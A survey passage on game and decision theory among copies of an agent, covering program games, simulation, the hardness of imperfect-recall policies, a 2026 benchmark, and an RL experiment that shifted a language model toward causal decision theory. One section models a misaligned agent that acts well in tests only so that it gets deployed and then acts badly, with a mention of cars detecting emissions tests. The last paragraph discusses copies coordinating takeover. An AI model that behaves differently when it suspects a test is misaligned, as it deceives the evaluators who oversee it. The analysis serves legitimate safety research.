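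Alice's behaviour also bears on the theorems about dependants, which require responses to be smooth or at least continuous. If she sees a sampled act, her probability of trusting rises linearly with the robot's probability of cooperating. If she sees the probabilities, her best reply jumps from walking out to full trust at r = 5/6. A self-interested player who can read a policy will often have a discontinuous response, so the predictor who poisons the wine at any chance of drinking is less contrived than it may seem.

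### Nested joint simulation

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study another setting, in which both players watch the same simulation. With probability p, the players see a simulation of themselves playing the same game before they act. The simulated players may also have seen a simulation first, again with probability p, and so on. Players at each level act only after all the deeper simulations have finished, so the deepest simulation is like the first round of a repeated game and the real game is like the last.

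The paper proves that this setting is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies, so any feasible and individually rational outcome can be an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues describe their programs with the shared random list as roughly a decentralised version of this joint simulation, since no central device has to run it.

In the small game, suppose both players cooperate unless they have seen a defection. A player who always defects gets 2 points with probability 1 − p, when no simulation takes place. Otherwise, the other player has seen the defection in a simulation and defects too. Always defecting therefore yields 2(1 − p) points on average and cooperating yields 1, so defecting is no better than cooperating if p is at least 1/2. Oesterheld's program has the same limit, with ε in place of 1 − p.

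Only the real game affects payoffs, but the simulated rounds matter because players cannot tell whether the round they are in is simulated. A player who has just watched four rounds may be about to play the real game, or may be in a simulated fifth round that another player will watch. If players could tell the difference, they could cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game, and the simulated history would provide no evidence of how they would really play.

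### Seeing only how alike the players are

Players may have much less information than a simulation would give them. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), they see only a number that measures how different their policies are. A simple policy, written (C, θ, D), cooperates if the observed difference is at most a threshold θ and defects otherwise.

In a version with the small game's payoffs, each player chooses a threshold and observes the distance between the two thresholds plus her own random error, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both choose a threshold of 1, the observed difference never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate and earn 1.

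Now suppose one player lowers her threshold by x, where x is at most 1/2, in order to defect more often. The distance between the thresholds is now x. Her own probability of cooperating falls to 1 − 2x, but the other player's falls too, to 1 − x. She earns

2(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 1,

so she gains nothing. If cooperating gave the other player 3 points instead of 2, she would earn 2 − x and lose by the change. With a gift of only 1.5 points, she would earn 0.5 + 0.5x and gain from it. The small game lies exactly on the boundary, so noisy information about similarity can support cooperation here only if the gift is worth at least twice its cost.

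*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also proves that, under suitable assumptions about the measure of difference, a player's equilibrium payoff is never lower than the best she could earn by appearing very different from her opponent. Full cooperation in the small game is therefore stable only if neither player cooperates with very dissimilar opponents more than half the time, since a defector would otherwise earn more than 1. The paper also shows that if either player in equilibrium treats the other as dissimilar, the two play an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which in this game is mutual defection.

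*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) builds similarity between players into its definition of equilibrium. A player considering a change of strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep the same strategy. If both cooperate in the small game, switching to defection yields an expected payoff of 2(1 − b), so cooperation is stable when b is at least 1/2. If both defect, switching to cooperation yields b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1, so defection is stable only when b is at most 1/2. This threshold is equivalent to Lewis's. If a counterpart matches the agent's act with probability r, the agent's cooperation raises the probability that the counterpart cooperates by 2r − 1, which equals 1/2 when r is 0.75.

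With several players, the probability that everyone else joins a change is the product of the individual probabilities. The paper shows that as this product approaches 1, no equilibrium can be much worse for a player than any strategy that all the players could share. The shortfall is at most the range of her payoffs times the probability that someone fails to join. But the paper also gives a two-player game that has an equilibrium when b is exactly 1 and none for any b strictly between 0 and 1, so even near-certain similarity does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

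### What each setting holds fixed

In all these settings, the test is whether a player would gain by changing her own choice while something else stays fixed. The settings differ in what stays fixed, and this can reverse the answer even when the payoffs are the same.

| Setting | What the player chooses | What she holds fixed | Best choice in the small game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | Her strategy | The other player's strategy | Defect |
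| Program game | Her program | The other player's program, but not its act | Cooperate against Oesterheld's program, if ε is below 1/2 |
| Paid simulation | Her strategy, when the other may simulate her | How often the other simulates, and the rule of replying in her own best interest | Defect |
| Problem with dependants | Her policy | The dependence function | Cooperate with an exact copy |

Simulation helped Alice and Bobble because Alice has a reason to trust a system that she has seen cooperate. Paid simulation does not help in the small game, because a player who knows that the other will cooperate still gains a point by defecting. Kovařík and colleagues assume that simulators always reply in their own best interest, so the simulator defects whatever she learns, and the simulated player gains nothing by cooperating. Oesterheld's program rewards cooperation because its author committed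 it to copying, even though it loses a point by copying a cooperator once it is running.

From one player's point of view, an opponent's submitted program is much like a dependant, because once it is fixed, it determines how the opponent's act varies with hers. But in a program game, the opponent must also be unwilling to replace the program. Oesterheld's program meets this condition against itself when ε is below 1/2. Nobody applies the condition to an exact copy, which has no separate choice to make, or to Newcomb's predictor, whose behaviour the literature generally treats as fixed, as Kovařík and colleagues note. A predictor who had to pay the million herself, and cared only about money, would always leave the second box empty.

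## Computing and learning policies against copies, 2021 to 2026

Most of the problems so far have only one or two probabilities to choose, so simple algebra can find the best policy. An agent with many copies, or with many decisions that look alike, may have thousands of probabilities to choose. Computer scientists have studied how hard it is to compute the policies each theory recommends in such cases. They have also studied which policies an agent reaches by trial and error, which are often not the ones that look best beforehand.

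### How hard the best policy is to find

When an agent can face the same decision more than once, its ex ante payoff is a polynomial in its action probabilities, as with the absentminded driver's 4p − 3p². In their 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues also show how to turn any polynomial into a decision problem whose ex ante payoff is that polynomial. Finding an ex ante optimal policy is therefore as hard as maximizing an arbitrary polynomial over the permitted probabilities.

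This task is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. It is NP-hard even if the agent faces only one kind of decision and makes it twice. An agent with one exact copy is in the same position.

For example, suppose the agent and its copy each name one guest from a party list, and the agent earns 1 if they name two different people who know each other. Let k be the size of the largest group of guests who all know one another. The best policy is to name each member of that group with probability 1/k, which earns 1 − 1/k on average. Finding k is NP-hard, so computing the best payoff is too, because k can be calculated from that payoff.

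A ratifiable policy is much easier to find. The agent can start with two guests who know each other and keep adding people who know everyone in the group, until nobody else fits. Naming each member with equal probability is ratifiable, because any outsider is a stranger to at least one member, so naming an outsider is no better than naming a member. But the group may be much smaller than the largest one possible. If it has 2 members and the largest has 50, the policy earns 0.5 instead of 0.98.

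An agent using EDT with double halving has no such shortcut in this game, because it accepts only the optimal policies when there is just one kind of decision.

### Why weaker standards are easier to meet

A CDT+GT policy is one from which no small change brings a first-order gain in ex ante payoff. One can therefore approach such a policy by repeatedly making small changes that raise the payoff. Because the payoff has an upper limit, it cannot keep rising this way forever.

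Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), compare the difficulty of the three standards for a single agent. The answer depends on how precisely the policy must meet the standard:

| What to find | Moderate precision | Very high precision |
|---|---|---|
| Whether any policy reaches a target payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| A policy acceptable under EDT with double halving | Polynomial time | PLS-complete |
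| A policy acceptable under CDT with GT | Polynomial time | CLS-complete |

PLS and CLS are classes of problems that always have a solution because some process of gradual improvement must end. Computer scientists believe that CLS problems are easier than the hardest PLS problems, but that neither class has fast algorithms in general. At moderate precision, the computation needed grows polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. This is manageable for an error of one in a thousand, but not for an error with fifty zeros after the decimal point. The results for EDT also assume a fixed limit on the number of acts available at each decision, and the party game has no such limit.

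It is also easier to check whether a policy meets the causalist's standard than whether it meets the evidentialist's or is ex ante optimal. A causalist's expected gain is linear in the probabilities of the present act, so checking each available act separately is enough. An evidentialist has to compare the policy with every mixture of acts, because a mixture can be better than any single act. Checking for ex ante optimality means comparing whole policies, including those that differ in several kinds of decision at once.

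When several players each reply optimally to the others, they may never reach a stable outcome. In one game with no Nash equilibrium, a footballer taking a penalty chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, when she has forgotten her first choice. She earns 3 if her two choices match and the goalkeeper jumps the other way, and loses 1 otherwise. The goalkeeper's payoffs are the reverse. If both players choose at random, she averages 0. She could raise this to 1 by always choosing left, but the goalkeeper would then always jump left.

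Choosing at random is still an equilibrium for causalists, because the shooter cannot improve her payoff by changing only one of her two choices. Such equilibria always exist, and Tewolde and colleagues show that finding one is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game where players forget nothing. There may be no equilibrium for evidentialists if the shooter's two decisions look alike.

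Tewolde and colleagues ask whether the relative ease of finding CDT+GT policies is a reason to prefer that standard, at least for some purposes. This ease is a good reason to use the standard when searching for a policy, but an agent that has found one still needs to compare that policy's ex ante payoff with those of other policies.

### The 2026 benchmark

These results concern the hardest cases, and typical cases may be easier. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues published the first collection of test problems of this kind in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (February 2026). They compared algorithms on 61 problems, the largest with about 23 million points in its decision tree.

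The problems belong to three families. In simulation problems, someone tests an agent before deploying it. In detection problems, an agent searches a network for people suitable for some purpose, such as donating blood, and must forget anyone it finds unsuitable. One version resembles Battleship with a player who forgets every miss. The third family is randomly generated problems, which guard against a biased choice of examples.

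Gurobi, a commercial program, searches for an ex ante optimal policy and can guarantee that the policy it finds is optimal. The other algorithms search only for a CDT+GT policy. Gradient descent changes the policy in the direction of steepest improvement, by steps of a chosen size, and AMSGrad adapts its steps to the gradients from earlier steps. For each act, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that act would have been than the policy in use, and then chooses acts in proportion to their positive totals. The variant RM+ resets negative totals to zero. Neither version requires a chosen step size.

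| Algorithm | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best payoff found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Most runs had a four-hour limit. Gurobi never finished on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 points, or on other problems with more than about 20,000. On a simulation problem with 13,000 points, Gurobi took over four minutes to find a policy worth 10.38, while RM+ found an equally good one in a second. RM+ had the best average rank for speed, even though Tewolde and colleagues tried several settings for both gradient descent and AMSGrad and reported the one that converged fastest for each.

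The CDT+GT policies were often very good. On every simulation problem, all the algorithms other than Gurobi reached the same payoff, which was optimal wherever Gurobi finished. These algorithms did worse on the random problems. On one with 42,000 points, Gurobi found a policy worth 0.69 before it ran out of time, while RM+ and AMSGrad settled at 0.65 and gradient descent reached only 0.55.

An algorithm can also end up with a payoff far below the best one. Tewolde and colleagues describe a family of problems in which the agent chooses a probability x and its payoff is (xᵏ − ε)²/ε. With ε = 0.1 and k = 20, the payoff is 0.1 at x = 0 and 8.1 at x = 1. But it falls as x rises from 0 to about 0.89, so an algorithm that starts in that range moves to x = 0 and stays there. About 89% of random starts end this way.

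Regret matching and gradient descent can also fail on different problems. If the payoff is 16x²(1 − x)², the best policy is x = 1/2. Regret matching takes such a large first step that it lands on 0 or 1, where the payoff and its slope are both 0, and it stays there. Gradient descent finds the optimum if it starts close enough. In another problem, gradient descent gets stuck at a poor policy in the middle, while regret matching jumps to a good one at the edge.

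### An agent that may be in a test

In the benchmark's simulation problems, the agent can't tell a test from deployment or remember earlier tests. Each time, it can act well or badly from the tester's point of view. If it acts badly in a test, the problem ends and it usually earns nothing. If it passes every test, the tester deploys it, and its next act determines what it earns.

Tewolde and colleagues, following earlier work by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, describe two benefits of such tests. The tests screen out misaligned agents, because an agent that sometimes acts badly is very unlikely to pass a long series of them. For example, an agent that acts badly 30% of the time has less than a 3% chance of passing ten. An agent that prefers to act well always passes. The tests also discipline misaligned agents by giving them a reason to act well most of the time, and perhaps always, so that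 they will be deployed.

In their simplest example, a misaligned agent earns 10 for acting badly in deployment and 1 for acting well. The tester runs up to two tests. Suppose that before each one there is a 4/5 chance that it goes ahead, and that otherwise deployment follows at once. The agent then faces no test with probability 0.2, one with probability 0.16 and two with probability 0.64. If it acts well with probability g, its ex ante payoff is

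(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

Always acting badly is worth 2 to the agent, and always acting well is worth 1. The agent does best by acting well about 55% of the time, which is worth about 2.43. Without tests it would always act badly, but with them the chance that it is deployed and then acts badly falls to about 22%.

Always acting badly is nevertheless a CDT+GT policy. An agent that expects to act badly has credence 4/5 that it is in the first test and 1/5 that it is deployed. Acting well would let it pass this test, but it expects to fail any second one, so passing is worth only 1/5 × 10 = 2. Acting well is therefore worth 4/5 × 2 + 1/5 × 1 = 1.8, while acting badly is worth 1/5 × 10 = 2. An algorithm that climbs in small steps reaches this policy only if it starts with g below about 0.02, so a few random starts will usually miss it.

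The more tests the agent faces, the more often it should act well. If it always faces n tests, its payoff is gⁿ(10 − 9g), where g is the probability that it acts well. The best policy is to act well 74% of the time with two tests and always with nine or more.

All this depends on the agent being unable to recognise a test. Tewolde and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the cars' software detected emissions tests. Their larger decision problems include several kinds of test and several rounds of deployment, such as testing a self-driving car in the city, on the highway and off-road. An agent may then behave well in one setting because it hopes to be deployed, and badly in another. The tester's behaviour is fixed in advance, like that of Newcomb's predictor, so the results don't show whether running that many tests would benefit the tester.

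### What reinforcement learning converges to

The benchmark's algorithms receive a full description of the problem, whereas a reinforcement learning agent tries acts, receives rewards and repeats what has worked. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that keep an estimate of each act's value and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. The rewards in its problems depend on the agent's policy as well as on its acts.

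For example, if a company has each of its self-driving cars choose at random every day between careful and aggressive driving, other drivers won't know which style a car is using and will treat it the same either way. Careful driving may then look better because it causes fewer accidents. But if people learn that these cars are always careful, they may start cutting them off. The experiment misses this response because it measures the effect of driving carefully on a given day, not the effect of a policy of always driving carefully.

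Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's policy converges, it can converge only to a ratifiable one. The theorem assumes that the agent eventually chooses acts with the highest estimated value almost always, and that its estimates become accurate for the policy it converges to. To meet the second condition, the agent must normally keep trying every act. If some act were better than those the policy uses, the agent would eventually notice and change its policy.

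In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of taking only that box. The clear box contains 5. One-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5, so the agent learns that two-boxing is always better by 5. As it two-boxes more often, p and both estimates fall. The policy's average payoff is 5 + 5p, so the agent ends up with 5 when it could have had 10.

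Ratifiable here means ratifiable for a causalist who is sure they are the real chooser. Under GT, the chooser might instead be the predictor's sample, in which case taking one box would gain 10. The learning algorithm doesn't account for this possibility, because it records the reward for an act only when the real agent takes it. A causalist with simulation-based beliefs would therefore one-box in a problem where these algorithms learn to two-box.

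The result also depends on what the predictor foresees. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor foresees each individual act with fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. With the usual prizes and 75% accuracy, the agent would learn to one-box because one-boxing pays more on average. Likewise, it would learn to cooperate with a copy that always repeated its exact act, but not with one that chose its act separately using the same policy.

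A ratifiable policy is not always the best one. In *Death in Damascus*, a problem by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a person can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he predicts the person will be. The only ratifiable policy, choosing each city with probability 1/2, is also the best. Other problems have several ratifiable policies, some better than others. If an agent and a copy each earn 2 when both choose a, 1 when both choose b and 0 otherwise, always choosing b is ratifiable even though always choosing a earns twice as much.

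The agent's policy may also never converge. One common method picks the act with the highest estimate except for occasional exploration, so it can never settle on choosing the two cities equally often. A softer method, which gives similar probabilities to acts with similar estimates, can do so if it reduces its randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-act problem in which even this method almost surely never converges, because the agent's policy moves away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close. In experiments with rock-paper-scissors against a copy, where the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning, agents kept switching between acts in longer and longer cycles.

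The condition is weaker for an agent that stops experimenting, since only the acts it keeps taking must be equally good. Always one-boxing meets this condition, so an agent that stopped trying two-boxing early could keep one-boxing. The theorem also does not cover policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each act. These include the methods commonly used to train language models.

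### Training a language model against its copies

An experiment from August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, used a policy-gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning (RL), to train Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The experimenters wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-off choice against another instance of the model with the same weights and prompt. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "defect", but the model reliably recognised the dilemma.

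Some prompts used the payoffs of the small game, in which a player can give up 1 point so that the other gets 2. In others, the reward for defecting against a cooperator was 10 instead of 2. At each of 70 training steps, the model answered every prompt 16 times. The experimenters graded each answer by its average score against the other 15 answers to the same prompt. Training then made answers with above-average grades more likely and those with below-average grades less likely.

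To see what this rewards, suppose that k of n answers cooperate in the small game. A defector gets 2 points from each of the k cooperators and nothing from the other defectors. A cooperator gets 1 point against each of the other k − 1 cooperators and loses 1 against each of the n − k defectors. Their grades are

- defector: 2k/(n − 1)
- cooperator: [(k − 1) − (n − k)]/(n − 1) = (2k − n − 1)/(n − 1).

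In a group of n answers, a defector's grade is always higher than a cooperator's by (n + 1)/(n − 1), which is 17/15, or about 1.13, when n is 16. One point of this gap is the point a cooperator loses by giving. The remaining 2/15 arises because no answer plays against itself, so a cooperator meets one fewer cooperator than a defector does. With the larger temptation, the gap is (8k + 17)/15, where k is the number of answers that cooperate. This is about 1.7 points if one answer cooperates and 9.1 if fifteen do.

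If all 16 answers cooperate, each earns 1, and if all defect, each earns 0. Training responds only to differences in grades within a group, so it doesn't favour either of these outcomes over the other. When a group contains both kinds of answer, the defecting answers always earn more, so training favoured defection and the model's average score fell.

### What changed in the model's views

The model unsurprisingly learned to defect. The experimenters were more interested in whether it would also come to favour CDT in discussion. They asked it 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and it chose CDT 3.4 times as often after training as before. Its other answers were mostly functional or updateless decision theory, and seldom EDT.

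They also used DTBench, a set of questions that Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. It includes 130 questions about attitudes, and each answer can agree with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. After training, 24 answers moved from EDT only to CDT only, and 2 moved the other way. The net change was about 32% of the answers that originally agreed with EDT only.

Of these 24 questions, 21 described concrete cases and three were abstract. Among the concrete cases, seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three were prisoner's dilemmas against copies and three were stag hunts, in which players gain by cooperating if the others do too. The two answers that moved towards EDT were also to abstract questions. The benchmark therefore shows that the change spread to other decision problems, but the evidence for a change in the model's general views comes mainly from the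 open question.

The effect of training also depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, the model answered yes 0 times out of 20 before training and 18 times out of 20 afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where many people favour cooperation, recommends irrational behaviour in the same problem, it never answered yes, before or after training. A model with a settled belief that cooperation is irrational should have answered both questions the same way.

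The experimenters say they have shown only that the effect is possible. They chose a simple setting in which observing it would take few resources, and they think companies are very unlikely to train models on problems that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. More realistic training may push models towards CDT much less strongly, although there may be far more such training. Other training might also easily reverse the effect. The experimenters propose that one team try to build realistic training that makes models favour CDT while another looks for ways to prevent it.

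### Objections and replies

One reader doubted that a language model has a single preference among decision theories, arguing that it can play many characters with different opinions and tends to give the answer the user is likely to want. For example, people who ask about functional decision theory often support it. This makes any one answer harder to interpret, but it does not explain why answers to the same question changed after training.

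Others objected to classifying answers only by EDT and CDT when the model mostly preferred other theories. A contributor to DTBench replied that its makers had limited its scope at first and would like to add questions about updatelessness. One reader who favours functional decision theory thought that this theory should also recommend defection in this setting. Another argued that subtracting the group average had made the game zero-sum without the model being told.

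Even an evidentialist might defect here. The copies share a probability p of cooperating but draw separately, so the model's own act is evidence about its copy's act only if the model is unsure what p is. If its estimate of p has mean m and variance v, cooperating raises the estimated chance that the copy cooperates by

v / [m(1 − m)].

In the small game, EDT recommends cooperation only if this ratio is more than 1/2. If the model is sure that p is either 0 or 1, the ratio is 1 and it should cooperate. If it considers every value of p equally likely, the ratio is 1/3 and it should defect. If it knows p exactly, it learns nothing new from its act. Learning to defect is therefore not in itself a sign of learning CDT, which is why the questions about attitudes matter.

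Several readers thought that a method must be faulty if scores fall under it. The experimenters replied that standard algorithms improve a policy while treating its copies as fixed, and that the trained model would outscore the original against the same opponent. A reader gave a similar argument for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the reward is 10p − x, where p is the model's probability of taking one box, and x is 1 if it takes one box and 0 if it takes both. All the answers in a group come from the same weights, so they share the same p, and answers that choose both boxes always score higher. This argument informally extends the reasoning behind Bell and colleagues' theorem to policy-gradient methods.

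Other ways of training could favour cooperation. If both players received the sum of their points, cooperating would add 1 point to the total whatever the other player did, and training would reinforce it. Another suggestion was to make small random changes to the weights and have each altered model play against its own copy. Cooperators would then tend to come from more cooperative models, whose copies also cooperate more. In the small game, cooperators would score higher on average than defectors exactly when v/[m(1 − m)] is more than 1/2, where m and v are now the mean and variance of p across the altered models. An evidentialist with that uncertainty about p would cooperate under the same condition.

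Stronger models have so far favoured CDT less, which is not what one might expect if ordinary training favours it. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in all 100 of their answers to the open question. One of DTBench's developers took this as evidence that companies do not yet do much of the kind of training that would favour CDT. Others pointed out that companies want their models to work well together, and so have a commercial reason to reward groups of copies jointly.

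Readers also disagreed about whether to prevent the effect. One argued that CDT makes models safer, since copies using it would find it harder to coordinate against people. The experimenters accept that CDT might hinder some takeover attempts by misaligned models, but they worry that CDT agents may be more likely to fight one another over territory and may miss some ways of avoiding the worst outcomes.
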